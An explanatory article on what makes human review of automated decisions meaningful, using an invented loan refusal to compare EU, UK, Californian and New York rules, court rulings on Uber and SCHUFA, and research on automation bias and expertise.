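# Meaningful human review of automated decisions: the reviewer's competence to judge a particular output

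## What is human review of an automated decision?

Human review of an automated decision means that a person checks a decision a computer system has made or proposed about somebody, and has the power to change it. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, welfare agencies to assess claims, and employers to sort job applicants. Some systems apply fixed rules, and others use a statistical model trained on past cases.

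Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* that a French law of January 1978 barred court decisions that assess human behaviour from resting solely on automated processing. An EU directive generalised the idea in 1995, and it is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. What the human reviewer must be able to do is much less settled. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who want a human in the process rarely specify that human's role.

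In an invented example, a woman applies to her bank for a loan of £10,000. The bank's scoring system averages the pay she received over the past twelve months. She normally takes home £2,800 a month, but for seven of those months she was on parental leave and received £800 a month, so the average is about £1,630. Her score falls below the bank's cut-off, and the system proposes a refusal with the reason "fall in income". She went back to full pay two months ago. An employee must now confirm the refusal or change it.

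Whether the refusal is wrong depends on facts that the average doesn't show, and the employee's job is to find them. If the applicant is back permanently at her old salary, the bank is about to turn away someone who can repay. If she has agreed to work half-time from next month, the lower figure is more accurate than the higher one.

### Where the reviewer can stand

Most writers sort reviewers by their position relative to a "loop". In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in for exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects that "human in the loop" is too vague to mean much in practice.

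In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) ask whether a decision would come out if the person did nothing. If not, the person is a gate. If so, the person is at most a switch, able to redirect a process that runs without them. A bank has a gate if no refusal letter goes out until an employee clicks "confirm", and a switch if the letters go out at five o'clock unless he stops them. The screen, employee and application may be identical in both arrangements, but if he goes home early without acting, the letters go out only in the second.

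Checking every output before it takes effect gives this applicant her best chance, since the employee can correct the refusal before she hears of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* ranks this as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as the caseload grows. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications that run on large language models, identifies a second cause of rubber-stamping, which is output so fluent that nobody thinks to question it. The employee also cannot fix the averaging rule, so the next parent back from leave will get the same proposed refusal, perhaps with a different employee reviewing it.

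One way to reduce reviewers' work is to let the system settle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. Whether a case gets human review then depends on whether the system treats it as doubtful. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that unusual cases will reach a human. It says a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed because nobody gave it a way to hand the case over.

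The system may not flag the parental-leave refusal as uncertain, because a model with no field for leave can't distinguish seven low months out of twelve from the ordinary record of someone who earns less. In that case, no employee sees the file. Designers can add explicit triggers for review, though these catch only the errors someone anticipated. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an operator when income records conflict with declared income, and a bank's system could do the same when deposits don't match the stated salary.

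An employee who reviews a decision after a complaint has the applicant's own account, which the first screen lacked. The applicant can, for example, send a letter from her employer confirming her salary and hours. But this review helps only people who complain, and an applicant who does not know why the bank refused her has little basis for a complaint. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses a loan as an example. It explains that an applicant might need to know what data the system processed, over what period, and which risk factors it identified before she could challenge the result. If the refusal letter mentions only "affordability", she may go to a more expensive lender instead of complaining. Even if she does complain, the refusal will have been in force until the review.

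Sampling finished cases protects any one applicant even less. If an auditor draws two refusals in every hundred, a refused applicant has only a 2% chance of having her case reviewed. Baum and Laux point out that periodic review of this kind affects future decisions, by changing settings or prompting retraining, but doesn't change the decision already made. They allow one exception: if the bank holds back a day's refusals until someone has reviewed the batch, the reviewer can still stop them, because they haven't taken effect, however many hours have passed. Sampling is useful for estimating how often the system goes wrong, provided the auditor can recognise a wrong refusal.

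System supervision, finally, means watching how the system behaves overall. A supervisor with a year of figures might notice that the bank refuses applicants with a recent gap in pay far more often than others on the same salary, and could have the income rule rewritten, which a reviewer of single cases cannot do. But the supervisor does nothing for the woman whose refusal is one entry in those figures, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that supervision at this level reveals individual harm late. Some supervision happens in advance, as when the bank forbids automatic refusals where the account shows parental pay.

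These positions call for different people. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of aggregate patterns, and compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. In their account, a developer may track how a model drifts over time while a subject specialist judges borderline cases. Someone who is good at spotting drift may lack the knowledge needed to judge a single case, such as how to read a payslip.

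### Involvement and intervention

Human involvement is a person's part in a decision before it takes effect, as when an employee considers the proposed refusal. It differs from human intervention, which is a review that the affected person requests after an automated decision, as when an employee opens the woman's complaint three weeks later.

UK law distinguishes meaningful human involvement from human intervention. A decision with meaningful involvement is not solely automated. Where that involvement is missing and the decision has significant effects, the right to human intervention applies as a safeguard. The ICO does not accept a token gesture or spot checks as either one. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains that spot checks are not meaningful involvement because some decisions would go through unchecked. They also do not qualify as intervention, since the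 person affected has to request the review.

### Being qualified and being able to tell

Suppose the employee holds a certificate in consumer lending, has passed the bank's course on its scoring system, and has authority to overturn a refusal. He has a category qualification, meaning a licence, degree, registration or job title that admits a person to a class of work. He has useful knowledge of what makes a loan affordable, roughly how the score works, and what the bank may not take into account.

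When he reviews the case, his screen shows the score, the cut-off and the words "fall in income". He has four minutes. He cannot see the monthly deposits, and the form has no box for leave, so a parent back on full pay looks the same on his screen as a person who lost one job and found a worse one. He therefore lacks case competence, which is the ability to tell, with the time and evidence available, whether one particular output is right. His training is adequate, and he may well have case competence if he is given twelve months of payslips and fifteen minutes.

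The reviewer may lose case competence again on the next file if the applicant is a self-employed fisherman who earns his income in four months of the year and the reviewer has never learned to read such accounts. Case competence depends on the case and the working conditions as well as the person, so a certificate from three years ago doesn't establish whether the reviewer has it today. Someone without a certificate may also be able to judge a point that a file raises. A payroll colleague with no lending certificate might recognise parental pay on a bank statement at a glance, but the bank's rules would keep that colleague from reviewing the file.

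### Rubber-stamping, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without assessing them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an uneven form of it in recruitment, in which a hiring manager considers the score and profile of a successful candidate, while another candidate is rejected with a click because of a low score. A high approval rate alone does not prove rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer of a good system will also approve nearly everything.

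Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence against it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes it as over-reliance on automated recommendations. For example, an employee reviewing an automated refusal opens the payslips, sees two months at full salary, and confirms the refusal anyway, assuming the system must have allowed for that.

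Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an automated output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *Human aversion?* (2025) traces the concept to 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people punish an algorithm's errors more heavily than identical errors by a human. An employee who remembers the system wrongly refusing two parents may start approving applicants whose income really has collapsed and who then cannot repay.

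### What review is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles that a human in an automated process might fill. These include improving accuracy, slowing the process down and preserving jobs, and several are unrelated to accuracy. The three purposes that matter most for the reviewer's competence are correcting errors, hearing individual circumstances, and keeping somebody answerable.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system named MIDAS to look for fraud. Without any human involvement, the system flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, charged them with fraud and, if they did not answer, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 percent were wrong, so the reviewers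 still let through many false accusations. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not cleanly measure what the reviewers contributed.

Research on decision systems also undercuts the assumption that a reviewer always adds accuracy. *Humanwashing* cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination could still do better than an unaided person.

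"Error" also covers several things. If the system had misread one of the woman's deposits, the employee would be correcting a factual mistake. In the case described, the arithmetic is right but the average is a poor guide to this borrower. Crootof, Kaminski and Price call fixing this kind of error situational correction. If the rule regularly marks down women because they take more parental leave, they would call fixing it bias correction. A reviewer who sees one file at a time would struggle to notice that pattern.

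The second purpose rests on an idea of fairness. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalisation from earlier cases. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) takes the less demanding view that a decision can use facts about other people and still be individualised, as long as the decision-maker does not ignore relevant facts about this person. On that view, the bank may use repayment statistics but is at fault for leaving out the parental leave.

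However, listening does not guarantee a better prediction. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes a 1943 study by Sarbin of 162 first-year college students. Counsellors who had interviews, test results and personal impressions predicted the students' grades slightly less well than an equation that used only school rank and an aptitude score. The counsellors had given too much weight to those same two numbers. An applicant may still have a claim to a hearing, but it has to be justified by something other than accuracy.

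Answerability means that an identifiable person can give reasons for the decision and take responsibility for it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that a reviewer who does not understand the basis of an output can only rationalise it after the fact. The EDPS cautions organisations against using the human to deflect accountability for what the system does.

A review can do well on one of these counts and fail on another. The employee might phone the woman, listen for twenty minutes, and sign a clear letter explaining why the bank refused her, while a policy he cannot change requires him to use the twelve-month average. She has had a hearing and an answer, but the refusal is still wrong. A colleague with the payslips and the authority to depart from the policy might reverse the refusal in two minutes without speaking to her.

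## What do laws and courts require of the reviewer?

Most laws on human review require the reviewer to have authority to change the decision and some knowledge of the automated system, but few require the ability to judge the particular case. The bank employee in the loan example has a lending certificate, has taken a course on the scoring system and has the power to overturn a refusal, so he would meet much of what most of these laws require. None of them specifies whether four minutes and a screen without payslips are enough, so regulators and courts have to decide that from the facts.

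### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's examples, which Rijo quotes, are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

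The description of the human reviewer comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, not from Article 22 of the GDPR itself. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence" to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

Authority is fairly easy to prove, because a firm can produce a job description or demonstrate that the "reverse" button works. Competence to change a decision is more ambiguous. It could mean knowing the bank's procedure for overrides, or being able to tell that parental leave explains an applicant's fall in income. The duty to consider all the relevant data favours the more demanding reading, since a reviewer can't weigh figures they don't know how to interpret. But the guidelines are not binding and don't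 cover how a firm should demonstrate competence. The Dutch data protection authority has since said more about this.

Rijo reports that on 5 February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced its inherited Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now take significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, although tighter limits remain for special category data such as health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's summary of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

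Article 22A also writes the test of meaningful human involvement into the statute. In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO lists five criteria for such involvement. The human should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- be free to change the decision and have the authority to do so;
- be "suitably trained and qualified" to follow the system's logic and outputs and to know its limits and risks;
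- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO calls the list non-exhaustive and expects the reviewer to apply it to every decision about a person, so it rejects spot checks. It also expects the organisation to record how the human was involved.

The training criterion concerns the system, so an employee could meet it by knowing exactly how a credit model weighs income and still be unable to read a fisherman's accounts. The criterion about data comes closer to competence to judge a particular case, but it describes what the reviewer does with the data without setting a standard for how well. The employee in the loan example would fail it anyway, because he cannot see the monthly deposits on which the score is based.

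The criteria are much harder to meet for some systems than for others. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The manager needs no special expertise to understand a list of arrival times, and could ask the employee about them. But the ICO warns that the complexity of profiling often makes it difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge the outcome fully. A manager who can judge the lateness warning may be unable to judge the same HR software's prediction that somebody is likely to resign.

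The reviewer has to act before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system does not count as review because it happens too early to influence any particular decision. Entering the data does not count either, because the machine still makes the decision.

The ICO has a similar list for human intervention, the review that someone requests after a decision. The list omits the word "logic", so this reviewer needs to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks. The later reviewer is otherwise better equipped, because the organisation should provide all the relevant data and the original facts, and the reviewer must consider any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation must respond within a month, or three if the request is complex. If reviewers regularly change decisions at this stage, the ICO treats that as a possible sign that the system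 is at fault.

The statutory test is in force, but the regulator's guidance on what "meaningful" means is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and its *Technology* page lists the final version for winter 2026. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, with the same role and powers (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

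### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their use. Its rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment, asylum, education and credit scoring, so they would apply to the bank in the loan example. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains how the act divides responsibility for human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority" and the necessary support.

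Article 14 requires AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The act does not generally require a person to check each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a watch list, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A bank might comply by supervising its loan system as a whole, without anyone reading the individual refusals.

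Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They think placing this duty on the provider is a problem. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls many of the other causes of the bias, including workload, training and the working environment. For example, the developer of the bank's scoring software can warn employees against over-relying on it, but only the bank can give them fifteen minutes to review each file.

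Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. They argue that the law demands more, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour would not make oversight effective. They also argue that deployers share the duty because of the word "competence" in Article 26(2). They call this reading plausible, and no court has settled it.

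A breach would be difficult to prove, because one mistaken approval rarely reveals automation bias. The reviewer might have made an ordinary error of judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine the conditions of the review, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. If an employee confirmed 90 refusals in six minutes, an expert could doubt the review without knowing which refusals were wrong.

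Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. In a hiring example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, the provider defines fairness as a selection rate for women of at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The ratio is 75%, so the output fails the provider's test. The reviewer may still judge it fair, and EU non-discrimination law does not settle the question by that ratio alone. With numbers this small, selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100%. A reviewer who applied the threshold mechanically would be following the manual but not showing much competence.

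None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, such as machinery. The law firm Steptoe's briefing *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) describes the act's core requirements as unchanged.

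One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which are supposed to turn the act's general terms into requirements a company can build to and test. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to current research on automation bias, which would define "competence" more specifically than the act does.

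The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must appoint enough people to oversee automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including the power to override them. The directive protects these reviewers from dismissal or discipline for using that power. Without that protection, reviewers who fear for their jobs may never override a decision.

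The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The worker receives written reasons and can ask for a review, and the platform must reply to that request within two weeks.

### California and New York

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing and employment. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. The rules define human involvement as requiring the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision,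 and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This definition is unusually concrete about the act of reviewing. A lender could not satisfy it by training an employee on the score and showing him nothing else, at least where other relevant information exists. It is less specific about the reviewer's ability, so an employee who looks at payslips and misunderstands them has arguably analysed them.

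New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), as signed in December 2024, required meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems for matters such as public benefits. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks, limitations and functions, be trained in its use, and have authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions. This definition required reviewers to know the system but not the subject of the decision, so a benefits officer could meet it without knowing how to assess a disability claim. A 2025 amendment cut the act back and put more emphasis on disclosure and on an inventory of the state's AI systems.

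### What the texts have in common

The table compares these texts with SB 1120, a California law on health insurance. "Not stated" means that the text does not settle the point, and a regulator or court might still interpret it as imposing a requirement.

| Text | Credential | Knowledge of the system | Competence on the case | Authority | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 with the European guidelines | Not stated | Not stated | "Competence" to change the decision; must consider all relevant data | Yes | Not stated | Degree of human involvement, in the impact assessment |
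| UK GDPR Article 22A with the ICO's draft guidance | "Suitably trained and qualified"; no particular credential | Logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Must take the relevant data and factors into account | Yes | Review must precede the decision's effect | How the human was involved |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Not stated | Capacities, limitations and automation bias | "Competence" for oversight, with no link to a single output | Yes | Not stated | Automatic logs of the system's operation |
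| California privacy regulations | Not stated | How to interpret and use the output | Must analyse the output and other relevant information | Yes | Not stated | Not part of the definition |
| LOADinG Act, as signed in 2024 | Not stated | Risks, limitations and functions | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not part of the definition |
| Platform Work Directive | Not stated | Training for the role | "Competence" for the role | Yes, with protection from dismissal | Reply to a worker within two weeks | Written reasons for restricting, suspending or ending an account |
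| California SB 1120 | Professional licence | Not stated | Competence on "the specific clinical issues" | Yes; no one else may deny care | Five business days, or 72 hours if urgent | Written clinical reasons and the reviewer's name |

The requirements on time are the weakest. Where a text sets a time limit, it caps how long the organisation may take to respond, which protects the person waiting for an answer. No text sets a minimum time for the reviewer to spend on each case. A firm that receives more requests than it expected can therefore meet a two-week deadline by spending less time on each, and the wording of the deadline doesn't prevent this. A reviewer could argue that an impossible caseload deprives them of "necessary support" under the AI Act, but no court has yet heard that argument.

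Authority, by contrast, appears in every row. Legislators may prefer to require it because an inspector can verify it quickly. Case competence varies from file to file, as the loan example showed, so a general statute can hardly specify it in advance for every kind of decision. A law that covers only one kind of decision has a better chance of specifying it.

### SB 1120 and the specific clinical issues

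The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) took effect in January 2025. It applies to utilisation review, in which a health insurer decides whether the treatment a doctor has requested is medically necessary. Under the law, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved", may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

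California already applied the competence wording to people who denied care, and SB 1120 extended it in 2024 to reviewers who work with algorithms. That history may explain why the wording concerns medicine and not software. The reviewer must understand the patient's condition but need not know how the tool reached its recommendation, so SB 1120 is the reverse of the LOADinG Act in this respect.

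The sentence leaves unclear whether a physician must be competent to judge the particular case or only licensed, because "competent" may describe only the other health care professional or the physician as well. If it describes only the other professional, a dermatologist reviewing a request for spinal surgery may refuse the operation. If it describes both, the insurer needs a physician who can evaluate spinal problems. Senator Josh Becker's office repeated the ambiguity in *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act*, which described the bill as reserving these decisions for a licensed doctor or another provider "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues of the case".

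Another provision suggests that the legislature expected some reviewers not to know enough to judge a case. If an insurer cannot decide in time because it needs to consult an expert reviewer, it must tell the doctor and patient, and name the expert. It can then wait for the missing information before deciding. None of the general laws in the table gives a reviewer, such as the bank employee with only two buttons, an equally explicit way to say that he can't judge a case.

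An insurer's ordinary staff may approve a request, but only a licensed professional may deny or modify one. The safeguard therefore does not cover wrongful approvals, which fits the law's purpose of protecting patients from wrongful refusals. It also reserves scarce expertise for cases where a mistake would leave someone without treatment.

When an insurer refuses care, it must give the clinical reasons in writing, and its letter to the treating physician must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The physician can then call and ask, for example, why the reviewer discounted a scan. A reviewer who had merely clicked "deny" would struggle to answer, so the rule is a modest test of competence, but only when the physician calls. The regulator checks compliance in its periodic surveys of insurers and can impose penalties.

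SB 1120 still does not fully require case competence. It specifies what the reviewer must consider but does not guarantee enough time to consider it. A spinal surgeon who is competent to evaluate spinal problems in general may have ninety seconds for a particular patient's file.

Florida and Arizona have tried different wording. A 2025 Florida bill, SB 794, would have required a "qualified human professional" to make any decision to deny an insurance claim. It defined that person as someone with authority under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny the claim, so a job in the claims department could be enough to qualify. Among other duties, the professional would have had to analyse the facts independently of any algorithm. The bill failed in 2025, and legislators filed it again for the 2026 session. Arizona's HB 2175, which passed in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to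 personally review certain denials and exercise independent medical judgement. It does not require the director's specialty to match the patient's condition.

### How courts have tested reviewers

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a reviewer was competent enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closest in April 2023, in a union-backed case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that software flagged the suspicious behaviour but that employees in a specialist team examined the signals and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

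The appeal court disagreed, holding that Uber had failed to show that human involvement in the decisions was much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and level of knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had no hearing before they lost their accounts. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated decisions under Article 22.

The judgment puts the burden on the company. Uber knew who its reviewers were and what they had seen, and the drivers had no way to find out, so the gaps in the evidence counted against Uber. The judgment also treats the reviewer's knowledge as part of the legal test, although the wording of Article 22 does not. But qualifications and level of knowledge are general facts about a reviewer. Another company could answer the same objection with CVs and training certificates, and a court might accept them without learning whether those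 employees ever noticed a false alarm. A driver whom the software flagged as faking trips would benefit more from evidence about their own file, such as whether the reviewer looked at the route map and for how long.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a later dispute over whether anyone had reviewed the company's decisions at all. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

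Uber contests this and has appealed. Reuters reported its position that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Sterling (2026), in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, cites a spokesperson as saying that the company's policies include human review. Such a policy would not settle the matter even if it existed throughout the period, because the regulator's finding concerns what happened to particular accounts. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports the view of the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. A driver who regains his account through a review four days later has still lost four days' income.

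The EU's Court of Justice also considered human involvement in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells this score to lenders. A consumer who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA disclosed little and argued that it only supplied information, while the lenders made the decisions.

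The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that the lender almost always refused applicants who scored below the required level. The Court of Justice was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted, the consumer would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only the bureau could give. Rijo writes that the ruling brought credit bureaus under Article 22 along with lenders.

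Under the ruling, a reviewer's signature at the end of the process may come too late to matter. Suppose the bank in the loan example buys its score from a bureau, and the employee who signs every refusal can't see how the bureau treated the months of parental leave. The bank can name a human who decided, but the bureau had in substance already made the decision, without anyone there looking at this applicant.

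The test depends on how much weight the lender gives the score, but a lender may have good reasons to give it great weight. A high approval rate does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, so a court has to ask what the employees looked at. The Amsterdam court asked Uber a similar question.

### Why a nominal reviewer is valuable to a firm

Under data protection law, decisions with meaningful human involvement are not subject to the rules for solely automated ones. An EU firm that shows such involvement doesn't need any of the three grounds in Article 22 of the GDPR. A UK firm doesn't have to offer the safeguards for automated decisions, including the right to human intervention. In California, the rules on automated decision-making technology don't apply to the decision. These exemptions give firms a reason to employ a reviewer even if the reviewer never changes a decision.

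An invented example shows the size of the incentive. A bank refuses 60,000 loans a year. If an employee spends fifteen minutes on each with the payslips, the reviews take 15,000 hours, or the working year of about nine people. If employees spend twenty seconds clicking "confirm", they need about 333 hours. The bank could instead admit that the refusals are automated and review only those that applicants challenge. If 2% of them do so and each review takes half an hour, that comes to 600 hours, plus the cost of explaining each refusal. The twenty-second click is the cheapest arrangement. It also gives the applicant the least, because nobody has considered her case and the bank will tell her that she has no data protection right to demand that someone should. (She may have a separate right to a review under the EU's Consumer Credit Directive.)

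If a bank employee's involvement is only a token click, the law still treats the decision as solely automated. The bank benefits from claiming that its staff decided only until someone examines what they do, which can take a long time. According to CNIL, the association representing the French Uber drivers complained in 2020, and the fine followed in 2026. The bank's claim also makes a challenge less likely. EU law entitles people to an explanation of automated decisions, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this must cover the procedure and principles actually applied. But an applicant whose letter says that "our lending team" refused her loan has no obvious reason to ask for that explanation.

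The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, notes that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This doesn't prove bad faith, because the standard has been vague enough for an honest compliance officer to get it wrong. The record that the ICO now expects would help whether or not the organisation acted in good faith. If it has to note what the reviewer saw and did on each file, it can't easily make a false claim of thorough review after a complaint arrives, although a pre-filled form could defeat the purpose.

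The UK's reform weakens the incentive somewhat. A UK bank may now automate ordinary lending decisions openly, so it gains less by pretending that a person made them. In the example, the difference is 267 hours and the work of writing explanations. The incentive remains stronger for decisions that use health data or other special category data, where the restrictions still apply, and in the EU, where a bank must find a ground in Article 22 before it can automate lending decisions.

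Legislators can also stop companies from avoiding legal duties by adding a human reviewer. The Platform Work Directive covers decisions that automated systems support as well as those they take, so a delivery platform does not escape its duties by having an employee approve the decisions. The AI Act's high-risk rules will likewise apply to a credit-scoring system whether or not an employee confirms its output. SB 1120 requires a human to decide every denial of care on medical grounds. An insurer could still break that law by having a physician sign a batch of denials unread, but the signatures would not release it from any of its other duties to the patient.

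## What does a professional qualification show about the ability to judge a particular output?

A professional qualification is useful evidence of a reviewer's competence, but it covers only part of what a reviewer needs to catch a wrong output. The lending certificate in the loan example suggests that the employee understands affordability, but not that he will recognise when a "fall in income" is due to parental leave.

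### Four abilities in one loan file

Case competence consists of four abilities: deciding the case unaided, knowing how this system fails, getting evidence from outside the system, and telling wrong outputs from right ones in the time allowed. A reviewer who lacks one of them can still approve a wrong refusal.

To decide the case without the score, the employee would have to work out from the application and twelve months of payslips whether the woman can repay £10,000. He would need to see that her pay is back at £2,800 a month, consider whether it will stay there, and compare it with her rent and childcare costs. Suppose the bank instead gives the file to an analyst who helped build the scoring system. The analyst knows that the score averages a year's pay, can open the payslips, and quickly sees that something is odd. But the analyst has never assessed a loan and can't say what repayments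 a household on £2,800 a month could afford, so clicks "confirm" despite the doubt.

In this case, knowing how the system fails means knowing that the score uses an average and has no field for leave. An experienced lender could decide the application well from the payslips, which he has permission to request. But if nobody has told him about the averaging, he may read "fall in income" as a fact about the applicant's present salary. He then has no reason to request the payslips, and the refusal goes out.

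Even a reviewer who understands the flaw needs outside evidence. Suppose 50 refusals this month give "fall in income" as the reason, and five of them concern parents who are back on full pay. A reviewer who knows about the averaging will suspect that some of the 50 are wrong, but he can't tell which without payslips. He can confirm them all and turn away five good borrowers, or reverse them all and lend to 45 people whose income really has dropped. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, which must be available before an overseer can notice and interpret them.

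The remaining ability depends partly on having enough time and partly on knowing where to look. A reviewer with the other three abilities has four minutes to check the payslips and opens them from oldest to newest. The first three show £2,800 and the next seven show £800. At 24 seconds each, he runs out of time after the tenth. He has seen the applicant's pay fall and stay down, as the system reported, but he has not opened the two latest payslips, which would have changed his mind. Someone with more practice on this kind of file would have started with the most recent one.

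### Why skill belongs to particular tasks

Research on expertise gives a reason to expect such gaps in qualified people. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within moments, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement. They agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and enough practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback to learn them.

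One of their examples is a group of neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it. The nurses could not at first explain how. Researchers went through specific incidents with them and identified a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with the same licence and twenty years on an adult ward might look for the wrong signs.

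Whole professions differ in the same way. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers had reached conflicting conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and personnel selectors. Skill tended to develop where outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the thing being judged was stable. A grain sample does not change during inspection, whereas a personnel selector has to forecast what somebody will do in a new job.

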